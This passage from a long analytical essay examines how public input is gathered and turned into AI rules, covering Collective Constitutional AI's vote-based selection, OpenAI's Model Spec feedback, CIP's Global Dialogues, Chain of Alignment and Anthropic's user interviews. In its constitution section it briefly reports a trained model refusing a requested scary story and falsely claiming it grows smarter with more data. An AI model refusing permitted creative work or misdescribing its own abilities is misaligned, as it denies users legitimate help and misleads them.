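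Polis analyzes only the votes on statements, not their content. Small and colleagues point out that the same calculations would work on pictures or audio. One advantage over sorting with a codebook is that people's wording stays intact and doesn't have to fit a category. But Polis can distinguish statements only by how people vote on them. If each person voted the same way on "the river is a relative" and "rivers should be clean," the software could not tell the two statements apart.

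Huang and colleagues selected statements by their group-aware consensus, or GAC. For a statement s, this is the product of the estimated rates of agreement in all the opinion groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s) × …

The estimate for each group is

P = (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of all votes)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and they matter little once many people have.

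In this project, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so it fails. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, and the statement passes. With groups of equal size, overall support is 85% for the first statement and 86% for the second.

Under this measure, a statement that everyone in one group likes still fails if only 70% of the other group agrees. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, presents the measure as a defence against the tyranny of the majority, since even a small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it. The measure is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours statements with support from people who usually disagree.

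This selection method lets a minority block other people's rules but gives it no way to get its own into the constitution. Proportional selection would instead give each group a share of the list that matches its size. The minority can block rules only if the software recognises it as a group. A handful of people with an unusual view of rivers would most likely be placed in one of the two large clusters, where their votes would hardly change the percentages.

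### How a statement can fail without opponents

A pass lowers a statement's score exactly as much as a disagreement does, because the formula counts it in the total number of votes but not in the number of agreements.

Here are two invented statements, each with 70 votes from each of two groups. That total of 140 is close to the real average of about 139 votes per statement (38,252 votes on 275 statements).

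| Statement | Votes in each group | Estimated agreement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI should always be polite | 62 agree, 8 disagree, 0 pass | 63/72 = 0.875 | 0.77 | Kept |
| An AI should not call a river a resource if someone regards it as a relative | 56 agree, 0 disagree, 14 pass | 57/72 = 0.792 | 0.63 | Dropped |

The rule about politeness was included even though 16 people voted against it. Nobody voted against the rule about rivers, but it was excluded because 28 people were unsure about it and passed on it. With 70 votes in each group, ten passes in each would have been enough to exclude it.

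Passes also affect how many people see a statement. Polis chooses what to show next partly at random, but it gives each statement a weight that includes this factor:

[share who agree × (1 − share who pass)]²

The full formula also favours statements that are new or that help to place people on the map. If two statements are equal in those respects, one with 70% agreement and 10% passes gets a weight of about 0.40, while one with 40% agreement and 50% passes gets 0.04. Polis therefore shows the second statement about a tenth as often, so its supporters have fewer chances to see it.

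This is sensible if the aim is to use people's time well, and many statements that confuse voters are just unclear. But voters will also tend to pass on ideas they have never come across, and open-ended elicitation is useful because it can find ideas that nobody had thought to ask about. Huang and colleagues did not examine which statements attracted passes in their project, but they list this as a gap and have published the data, so someone else could check.

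### A cut-off taken from Anthropic's own rules

The threshold of 0.723 resulted from matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in its 58 principles, many of which contained more than one. Two researchers independently split the public's statements into ideas in the same way. The team then added statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until it had 95 ideas, and the score of the last statement added became the threshold. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below the threshold.

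The team wanted to reduce the risk that training would go wrong, because its method had worked with a constitution of a certain length and density, and nobody knew how well it would work with a much longer and more repetitive one. Keeping the two constitutions similar in length also made the comparison between them cleaner. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point, and that they could instead have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight.

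These are good reasons for an experiment, but they also mean that the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how much of the public's input was used. If that constitution had contained 150 ideas, statements that 80% of both groups supported might have become rules.

### Before and after merging

Many of the surviving statements overlapped, so three researchers independently decided which ones to combine and then settled their disagreements by discussion. Most of the results are unobjectionable. For example, the researchers combined "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers" into one rule that kept both parts, and they left "The AI must respect human autonomy" unchanged.

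In other cases part of the meaning disappeared:

| A statement before merging | The rule it went into | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans" | Which response is "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity"? | What the AI wants |
| "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans" | Choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" | The AI's ambitions |
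| "AI should only be used as a tool for good" | Choose the response "most oriented towards the good", which most contributes to it | A limit on what people do with AI |
| "The AI should show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" | Choose the response that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion" | Concern for all |

The rows about eradicating and ruling humans are the most interesting, because they come close to a category difference. Some participants wrote about what an AI does and others about what it wishes. Someone who worries about an AI's wishes would not be satisfied by one that behaves perfectly while wanting people gone. After merging, only the behaviour was left. (A rule against "jealousy towards humans" did survive, so the final list isn't entirely silent on the subject of what AIs feel.)

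The researchers then rewrote each statement as an instruction to the grader, usually beginning with "Choose the response that", which produced a constitution of 75 principles. They intended only a light edit, but it turned wishes about an AI system into preferences between two pieces of text. One rule is "Choose the response that is least scary." The person who wrote it may well have meant that AI itself should not be frightening. When the team asked the model trained on these principles for a very scary story about death, it refused, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution started telling one.

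Another rule favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the team asked whether it could learn new things, the model with this rule answered "Absolutely!" and claimed that it became smarter with more data. The other model replied that its knowledge had been fixed in training. The participant who wrote the rule presumably wanted an AI that learns, but the resulting model only claimed to learn.

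In its blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic says it removed duplicate statements partly because participants had not all seen each other's statements, so repetition might not reflect real support. It also says that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that it is not sure it made the right choice.

Huang and colleagues defend the whole procedure on similar grounds. All participants had an equal chance to write and vote, and people may accept rules they dislike if the process was fair. To limit their own influence, the researchers used a formula for selection, worked independently before comparing notes, and changed wording as little as they could. They also listed their decisions so others could criticise them. This defence is reasonable, and more open than most companies offer. But agreement among three researchers shows only that they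 read the statements alike. Participants had no chance to review a merged rule and object that it was no longer what they meant.

### Rules for settling conflicts

Huang and colleagues give examples of statements that the vote eliminated, including four that had too little support overall: that AI should not follow the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion in its training, that it should not give advice, that it should have emotion, and that it "should be an ordained minister". A useful vote has to be able to reject statements, but the ones about emotion and ordination concern what kind of being an AI is or could become. The statement about ordination may have been a joke, but vote counts can't show whether a statement was meant seriously.

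Two more statements failed because the groups disagreed about them. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. The paper calls these conflicting public statements, but the researchers wrote both of them, as numbers 19 and 20 on the list of seeds.

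The constitution does include milder versions of both ideas. One rule favours the response that "most encourages the common good between humans", and another the response that "most respects human autonomy". Hardly anyone objects to either, but the constitution doesn't indicate which should give way when they conflict. The selection method makes this omission likely, because a statement that ranks one value above another will usually annoy people who rank them the other way round, and so lose agreement in at least one group.

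The paper acknowledges that it did not address trade-offs between principles. It included each principle independently, which left trade-offs "up to the model", and it says that such choices will need much more human input and care. It also gave every principle equal weight, although some probably mattered more to people than others. When a response was better on one of the values the public chose but worse on another, the grader decided what to do. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes that public input will settle contested questions.

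The project's most encouraging finding is that people mostly agreed. Huang and colleagues scored how divided the votes on each statement were, from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split between agreement and disagreement), and the median was 0.25. They suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. That may be true, but statements such as "AI should be good oriented" were unlikely to divide Democrats from Republicans in the first place.

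### What the trained model did

The team trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small Claude model of the time. One used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the helpfulness data and the random seeds.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's own share about half of their concepts. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the two side by side. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often describes good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Some of the overlap is weaker evidence of agreement, because the researchers had included ideas from Anthropic's version among the seed statements for the public vote.

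Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public constitution, written by a thousand Americans, has none, even though respect for non-Western perspectives was one of the seed statements. It does have a rule about accepting people of different races and religions, but Anthropic's principles might have served people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures better on this point.

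On tests of knowledge and school mathematics, the models scored almost the same (72.3% against 72.4%, and 85.6% against 85.2%). On a test of stereotypes whose questions don't contain enough information to justify an answer, the public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. It trained only one model on each constitution, so it is unknown how much the result would vary between training runs.

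People who compared the models in conversation found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just statistically significant, though they call the models equivalent in the abstract.

On OpinionQA, the multiple-choice test that Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew polls, the model with the public's rules was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model to every US political group's survey answers. Collective Constitutional AI attributes this to refusals. The public had asked for an unbiased AI, so the model more often declined to give political opinions, and a refusal doesn't match any group's answer.

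Public input therefore made the model slightly worse at matching the distribution of Americans' opinions. But matching Americans' opinions is a different aim from doing what Americans want an AI to do, and participants in this project mostly wanted it not to express opinions. A fixed survey about politics would not have revealed that preference. This is a good reason to ask people about AI directly, whether or not their exact wording is kept.

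There is little other evidence that the model followed its constitution. The team did not measure this directly and relied on examples from prompts that two of the authors had designed to bring out differences. They asked, for instance, whether companies should be allowed to dump toxic waste into rivers. The public model would not recommend it because of the harm to the environment and people's health, while the other model would not discuss environmental policy. The public model's reply is more useful, but it treats the river only as part of the environment, while the woman by the river considers it a relative.

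Some training decisions had little to do with anyone's values. The developers used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some public principles may not have applied to any of the prompts. A rule that never affects a choice between two responses has no effect on the model, however many people voted for it. Early versions of both models were also so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful behaviour. The developers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and found that the weighting mattered far more than they had expected.

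### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2023

When the project launched, CIP hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models. Only a little of that has happened. In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document written by its own staff, which makes the influence of any single public statement hard to trace.

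OpenAI has gone further in using public input, though by a very different method. Its Model Spec is a public document setting out how its models should behave. In February 2025, the company reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in detail.

About 1,000 people took part. They lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjective matters, explained their choices in their own words, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added their own. Participants did not write rules or read the Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and differed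 mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model looked at rankings and written reasons, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to people's. The written reasons could influence which changes the model proposed, but not which ones it kept. Two people who ranked the same response first for incompatible reasons would count as agreeing.

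In the other version, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and a model then judged whether participants' explanations supported, contradicted or did not address them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference they had left implicit and the automated method had missed. OpenAI expects the human method to become impractical as the number of participants grows.

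Participants had no say over the final wording. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its proposals with them and may have misread what they meant. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for later research. Its internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included guidance on political content. Two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed erotica for adults and more tailored political content. On the political proposal, OpenAI was worried about large-scale targeted persuasion, a risk that participants had no reason to consider when judging one response at a time.

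OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) reports that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024. The feedback came through forms, public criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs". The public has therefore influenced the rules behind some of the most widely used models, though staff from across the company still approve the final text. OpenAI used the public's input as evidence when writing the rules itself, whereas some participants in Collective Constitutional AI could find their own sentences in the constitution.

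### Rules for smaller communities

To keep more of people's reasoning, *Beyond Preferences* (2026) builds a constitution from users' general statements about what they value in AI and the reasons they give for preferring one response to another. It reports that people liked this constitution better, both for themselves and for widespread use, than one from an earlier method that inferred principles from preferences.

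CIP used the original process with much smaller groups. Its *Community Models* describes constitutions by Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. Each group wrote and voted on principles in Polis, and CIP again used group-aware consensus to select among them. CIP's software checks each draft response against the constitution and revises it before the user sees it, instead of retraining a model.

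All three groups finished their constitutions, but members often made little use of the chatbots. CIP concluded that people can already get what they want from a personal assistant by asking for it, and that shared rules matter more in places such as schools, hospitals and courts, where no individual controls the system. It also found that participants tended to start with abstract values such as fairness, and had more trouble explaining how an AI should act on them.

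The former prisoners nevertheless produced a very concrete rule that the AI should always prioritise contact with a lawyer over contact with a parole officer. They knew that a therapist employed by a parole department can share what a client says, and that standard advice can put people in their position at risk. CIP thinks outside experts would probably not have identified this need. These voters understood the rule's purpose, whereas in a sample of the general public, people who had never met a parole officer might well have voted "pass" on it.

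## Worldwide dialogues run by the Collective Intelligence Project

CIP's community models each serve a small group with a shared experience. Its largest project, Global Dialogues, instead asks roughly a thousand people worldwide questions about AI about every two months. CIP launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, after a pilot with 1,200 people in 68 countries. In its review *2024*, CIP says the pilot cost between a hundredth and a tenth as much as in-person deliberation, which can cost millions of dollars.

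### How a round works

Prolific, a company with a large pool of online study participants, recruits people for the dialogues. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's own website, describes the procedure. Each region of the world gets places in proportion to its population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's population, gets 8.5% of the places. Prolific also sets quotas by sex and country where it has many people to choose from, and elsewhere gives places to whoever signs up first. Software and human translators put the questions into seven languages, and a session lasts about 30 minutes.

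In its reports on 2025, CIP describes its participants as "a representative sample of the globe". It is more careful in a note on the eighth round, where it reports that 67% of participants were under 35, most were urban, and all had reliable internet access.

The sessions run on Remesh, a platform that companies also use for market research. Participants type an answer to an open question, then vote on a selection of other people's answers, which the software translates for them. Because nobody can vote on a thousand answers, the software predicts the missing votes. According to Remesh's *The world's first collective dialogue system*, it does this by combining the meaning of each answer with collaborative filtering, the technique streaming services use to predict whether someone will like a film based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. The resulting "percent agree" score estimates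 what share of participants would agree with an answer if they had all seen it.

A large part of that score can come from predicted votes. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, used the same platform with about 300 people at a time and collected around ten real votes per statement. At that rate, a religious group that makes up 5% of the sample casts half a vote per statement on average, and software predicts the group's other votes.

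Suppose the woman by the river writes "The river is my relative" on Remesh, and ten people vote on it. Remesh's model may treat her answer as similar to answers about clean rivers and predict that people who liked those will like hers too. Her answer could then score well on the predicted votes of people who never saw it and might have found it baffling. The software would have merged her view with a different one before any analyst read it. Polis, by contrast, does not use the meaning of statements.

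### What "deliberative" can mean

Much of a round is an ordinary survey. The pilot had forty questions on scenarios, values, outcomes and cultural preferences. CIP's account of the eighth round draws on more than 25 questions, at least two of them open-ended. One asked people to explain a choice they had just made, and another what makes a job good.

In *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, CIP writes that the dialogues are designed to bring out "considered judgments" after people have encountered trade-offs, disagreement and collective reasoning. How well this describes a round depends on what counts as deliberation. In a demanding sense, deliberation requires people to give reasons, hear replies and sometimes change their minds. When a question on Remesh asks for reasons, participants read and vote on each other's answers, but the process has no step for them to reply to one another,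 ask for clarification or offer a compromise.

At an event recorded in OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and a research fellow at CIP, described AI-facilitated rooms of ten people in Taiwan, where opponents of a local project moved towards "maybe in my backyard, if you do this". Tang said Global Dialogues is an attempt to do this with thousands of people. But the opponents in Tang's example were bargaining, which requires someone to respond to their conditions.

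The dialogues are deliberative in a weaker sense, in that people consider a scenario and see what others think before they finish. This probably does some good. CIP could measure how much by asking the same question before and after the voting and publishing how many people changed their answer.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation* argues that the questions guiding a dialogue are never neutral, because they shape how participants understand the problem. *Global Dialogues*, CIP's description of the project, invites AI companies, governments, research labs and civil society groups to submit questions. This makes it more likely that somebody will use the answers, but it also means that institutions decide what the public discusses. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian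 peacebuilders, guarded against this by having a group with members from all sides review the draft questions and have them revised until it found them acceptable.

### One open question in the eighth round

In the eighth round, CIP asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how the world should share the wealth that AI creates. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* presents the results. One question described two futures in which AI handles most tasks. In a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", people work shorter hours in better conditions, and in a "Guaranteed Income Society", work is no longer central to life. Participants favored the jobs society by 52% to 39%, and then explained their preference in their own words.

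One participant who chose jobs wrote, "Because working is part of my purpose in life", and got 60% agreement. CIP summarises the reasons for choosing jobs as identity, purpose and social connection. It illustrates this with three answers, but the third, with 59% agreement, doesn't fit the summary because its writer fears that a society without jobs would have more crime and drug problems. Both people chose the same option, but the first values work in their own life and the other worries about what people will do without it. An AI that advises on welfare policy would need to know which reason people had.

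CIP noticed this difference when it compared groups. One participant wrote that a guaranteed income could bring dullness and violence from boredom. An estimated 10% of Buddhist participants agreed with this statement, compared with 74% of participants in Western Asia. CIP concludes that people disagree more about why they prefer jobs than about whether they do. This is an improvement over the fixed item, although the exact percentages for small groups are not very reliable.

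Of the explanations CIP quotes, the one with the highest agreement (72%) came from an undecided participant, who wrote that an income brings freedom but that work often gives people purpose and connection. At most 9% of the sample was undecided, and CIP's account doesn't make clear whether everyone voted on the undecided participants' explanations or only the undecided did. If only the undecided voted, the 72% is a share of fewer than a hundred people.

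The fixed item also limited what people could say afterwards. Someone who explains why she prefers guaranteed jobs has already accepted a choice between jobs and income. A woman who looks after her elderly parents all day might object that the question treats her as someone who doesn't work. Her objection is about what belongs in the category of work, and the format leaves little room for it except among the undecided.

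CIP reports other answers only as percentages:

- Participants defined a good job in their own terms. CIP quotes none of the definitions and reports only that 26.6% thought their own job met their standard, although 66.8% thought it made a meaningful contribution to the world.
- Asked what would make AI beneficial for their community, 21% named jobs, 21% healthcare and 21% education.
- Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose the reason that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% compensation for lost jobs, and 13% payment for personal data.

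The last of these gave the publication its title. CIP infers that people see AI as a collective achievement and "draw the logical conclusion". But CIP calls the first reason the "plurality choice", which suggests that people picked it from a list. If so, the project's main finding about people's moral reasoning comes from a fixed survey item, and 46% is the share who thought that reason was the best of those offered. Schuman and Presser's job experiments show how different the answers might have been without a list.

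### The 2025 index

CIP combined a year of rounds into an index of how people use AI, how far they trust it and what they expect from it. *How the World Lives with AI* gives these results, from seven rounds and more than 6,000 people in 70 countries:

| Topic | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Trust | 55% trust AI chatbots, about 34% trust the companies that make them |
| Emotional support | 67% use AI for it at least monthly, 43% weekly, 15% daily |
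| Beliefs | 44.5% feel more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI, 4.8% less certain |
| Companions | 54% find them acceptable for lonely people, 11% would consider a romance with an AI |
| Children | 80.7% see AI as a valuable educational tool, 87.4% fear emotional dependency |
| Work | 28% expect AI to make good jobs more available, 55% less |

The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in their makers is large, and it matters for regulation. The index also compares chatbots with politicians, but sources report those figures differently. Slachmuijlder, in *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, reports that 58% of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The index instead gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots *more* than elected representatives, which doesn't follow, since a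 person can trust both and trust the official more. *Democracy and AI* gives 58% as the share who think AI could make better decisions for them than local representatives, but the index puts agreement with almost the same statement at 37%.

The findings on AI consciousness show most clearly what open answers can add. In one round, 36.3% of 1,023 people had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. CIP summarizes this as one in three people believing their AI might be conscious, but the question combined two quite different experiences. The people who said yes then described in their own words what had given them that impression. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, quotes five of their answers. One person wrote that the AI "was able to give the feedback I expected", another that it selected the tasks they needed, and a third that it gave great suggestions.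 These people had found the AI useful and felt understood, but it is far from clear that they thought it was conscious.

Agnew also reports that people who had sensed consciousness in an AI tended to explain their answers by citing personal experience, while those who never had tended to reject the idea categorically. If the second group meant that a machine is not the sort of thing that can be conscious, more evidence of clever behaviour won't change their minds. This is about the closest thing to a category difference in the published findings, and a yes-or-no item would not have captured it. CIP gives this pattern one sentence and headlines the 36.3% figure.

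The regional figures need particular caution. In *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, CIP reports that agreement on AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America, and concludes that universal rules for AI will fail. But Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so its proportional share of a round of a thousand people is about ten. Slachmuijlder counts 230 population segments in the fourth round. With that many small groups, the highest and lowest figures will be far apart even if the underlying views are fairly similar.

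### Turning answers into tests of models

CIP wants the data to influence AI models and has built two kinds of test. One checks whether a model can predict a group's answers. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* gives the example of young urban women in the United States. The tester tells the model how this group answered some earlier questions, for instance that 70% found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The model must then predict what share of the group chose each answer to a new question about emotional bonds with chatbots. The score depends on how close the prediction is to the real distribution.

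This test is sensible because if a government uses a model to simulate rural voters, someone should check the simulation against actual rural voters. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives reason to worry about such simulations. It tested models of individual people on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies and describes distortions in the models.

But the test again scores models on how well they predict the distribution of answers. It requires a list of answer options, so the open answers cannot count towards the score. A model could predict perfectly that 36.3% of respondents would say yes to the question about consciousness, yet fail to identify that some of them meant "it gave me good advice".

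The other kind of test keeps more of the content because its criteria can state distinctions in words. Through a platform called Weval, people without technical training can write questions for AI models and criteria for judging the responses. The woman by the river, for example, could write a criterion that marks down any response that calls her river a resource. *Democracy and AI* describes how about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias, with over 70% consensus across the political groups. In Sri Lanka, CIP and local organisations tested models on practical questions before the 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied the local context.

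CIP reports that organisations including Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used findings from the dialogues to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It does not trace any model's behaviour to a participant's statement.

### Chain of Alignment

Chain of Alignment, by Konya and colleagues, is the fullest published method for turning this kind of dialogue into rules for a model. They point out that when people judge AI responses directly, their judgements mix what they want with their predictions of what will work. Someone who wants a person in crisis to survive may prefer a response that would do harm, because she is not a doctor. The researchers therefore asked the public only for objectives, meaning the outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and the values it should respect in doing so. They left it to experts to find rules that would achieve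 these objectives.

The subject was mental health, in three areas: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans wrote more than 1,000 statements and voted on a few each. Software predicted the other votes, and the researchers ranked the statements by a form of bridging-based ranking called max-min:

score(s) = the lowest rate of agreement with s in any group

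If 88% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 58% of people over 55 agree with a statement, its score is 0.58, the lowest of the three rates. The researchers chose the groups beforehand, by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, party, education, income, AI use and optimism about AI. Polis instead finds its groups from the votes and multiplies their rates of agreement. In both methods, a group can block a statement only if it is one of the groups being scored.

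GPT-4 condensed the statements that scored above about 50% into draft objectives, and seven mental health experts revised them. About 300 more members of the public then voted on the revised objectives. An objective was kept if more than 75% of people supported it overall and more than 66% in every group. Konya and colleagues admit that these thresholds are based on "handwavey notions" of a supermajority.

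Support for the three sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%, plus or minus 2 points, and at least 92% in every group. These figures describe support for each set as a whole, so they don't show that 96% of people backed every objective in it. The margin covers only chance variation in who took part. The sample matched Americans reasonably well on age, gender and party, but only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of the public in a Pew survey, and 6% were Hispanic, compared with 19% of American adults.

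The experts and GPT-4 produced between 9 and 27 rules for each area. Experts then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's score for an objective was the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt. For example, if four of seven experts expect a rule to help, one expects it to hurt and two see no effect, the score is (4 − 1) / 7 = 0.43. The rule's weight was its average score over all objectives in its area. GPT-4o then graded how well a response followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the response's total was the weighted average of the grades.

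Take two rules with weights of 0.50 and 0.25. A response that fully follows the first and half breaks the second scores

(0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × (−0.5)) / 0.75 = 0.5

The formula is a case of full commensuration because it puts all the rules on one scale, where following one can offset breaking another. For example, two of the project's rules for high-risk situations are to acknowledge the user's distress immediately and to avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave a partner. Under the formula, a warm opening partly makes up for the bad advice, however dangerous the advice is. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the formula treats the rules as independent and that later work should account for how they interact.

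To check the scores, the researchers had experts rate 65 responses directly against the objectives. The correlation between the scores and the ratings was 0.841, which is strong for such a simple formula, though with only 65 responses the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.90. Giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation only to 0.833, so the experts' weights made little difference.

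The correlation shows that a model can apply the experts' rules much as experts would. Nobody asked the public to look at the responses. The score therefore measures agreement with "public will" only if the objectives mean the same thing to the public as they did to the experts.

### What nearly everyone can support

The example objectives that Konya and colleagues publish include helping the user understand the issue better, helping the user avoid impulsive actions, and having the chatbot show compassion. It would be odd to vote against any of these, and it is hard to say what someone who did would want instead.

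Konya and colleagues modelled their process on an earlier one, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). The earlier process produced a mental health policy specifying how a chatbot should behave, and 76% of the American public supported it. The team suspects that their own rules got 20 points more support because they avoided disagreements about what works, since people who want the same outcome may disagree about how to reach it. That is surely part of the explanation, but general wording would also raise support, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Researchers could test this by showing the public pairs of responses that score very differently under the rules. If nearly everyone preferred the higher-scoring responses, general wording alone would not explain the agreement.

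The objectives can also conflict. One is that the user feels validated and reassured, and another is that the user does not come away with a "clinically inaccurate perception of mental health". Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he hears his dead grandmother's voice, and that his community considers this an honour. Reassuring him serves the first objective, but the second seems to require telling him that the voice may be a symptom. Public support for both objectives doesn't show what people would want in this case, and the word "clinically" already commits the chatbot to a medical interpretation. The man might well have voted for the second objective himself without expecting it to apply to his grandmother's voice.

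Near-unanimous agreement is still useful. A company that ignored an objective with 96% support would have to justify that decision, and in a crisis the shared objectives may cover most of what matters. Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that they looked for shared will and left conflicting views to later work. But a score built only on shared objectives becomes a problem when it is used as a general measure of what the public wants.

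### Reading the answers again

Defenders of open-ended elicitation have a good reply to much of this, which is that CIP publishes the data from Global Dialogues, so researchers can correct a bad summary. For example, a researcher could read the explanations from the roughly 370 people who had felt understood by an AI or thought it seemed conscious, and count the two groups separately. This isn't possible for the 22 Egyptians whose answer to Question 111 was recorded only as the code for "other".

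People have already started to reuse the data. More than 500 participants from 30 countries entered a competition that CIP describes in *Global Dialogues Challenge*. One winner, Megha Goel, built a tool that records what models miss by having people and an AI write limericks around words that don't translate well. *Beyond the Hype*, a project made for the same competition, instead presents a method for turning "thousands of global voices into quantifiable data". People can use open data to recover distinctions, but they can also discard them again by counting answers, which is quicker than reading them.

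Reanalysis cannot repair some losses that occur when the input is collected. If a question made people choose between jobs and income, their explanations are mostly about jobs and income. If a view got only ten votes, a later analyst can discard the predicted votes but cannot learn what the other participants would have thought of it. The analyst also cannot ask the man what he meant by his grandmother's voice. A corrected reading published a year later changes a model only if its developer uses it, and nothing in these projects requires that.

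## Interviews and small-group discussions

An interviewer or another member of a discussion group could have asked the man what he meant by his grandmother's voice. In late 2025 Anthropic had Claude interview tens of thousands of its users, and several research teams have brought small groups together for hours at a time. Both approaches get much longer answers than a vote or a text box does.

### Claude interviews 80,508 users

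For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer was a version of Claude that asked everyone the same main questions and improvised follow-ups.

Some participants have published their transcripts, including a complete one in *anthropic research subject #80,508* and another in *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*. Claude began by asking what they had last used a chatbot for. It then asked what they would choose if they could "wave a magic wand and AI could help" with anything in their lives. In the complete transcript, Claude then asked about a time when AI had felt like a step towards that vision, and about ways AI might develop that would be "contrary to your vision or what you value". It ended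 by asking if there was anything to add.

Most follow-up questions were about why something mattered. According to Anthropic, the answers often changed what people seemed to want, so that a wish to automate emails turned out to be a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia was glad to have cooked with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks, which a survey item about productivity would not have captured.

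Classifiers built on Claude then assigned each person one main wish:

| Main wish | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on harder work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Self-understanding, therapy, companionship, health |
| Life management | 13.5% | Schedules, organisation, less to keep in one's head |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Time for family, friends, hobbies, travel and rest |
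| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income, investments, an end to money worries |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate and inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | New skills and subjects |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Art, games, music, films, books |

These shares add up to 98.9%, and another 1% of people expressed no wish. Claude therefore placed practically everyone who wanted something in one of nine categories, leaving almost no one for an "other" category. Anthropic's categories can cover nearly everyone because they are much broader than the options on Schuman and Presser's card.

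The categories also group together people who want very different things. Among those whose main wish was personal transformation, 8% wanted help with their physical health and 5%, or roughly 550 people, wanted a romantic connection with an AI. Someone who wants a romance with an AI presumably disagrees with someone who wants a fitness coach about what an AI is, not only about what to use it for. The main chart doesn't show this difference, although it is one of the clearest of its kind in the study.

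The label "financial independence" has a similar problem, since it doesn't fit some of the answers it covers. It was most common in East Asia, at 15%, and when the researchers read the responses there, they noticed that many connected it with duties to family. One Korean user needed money to look after their parents in retirement.

### One main wish per person

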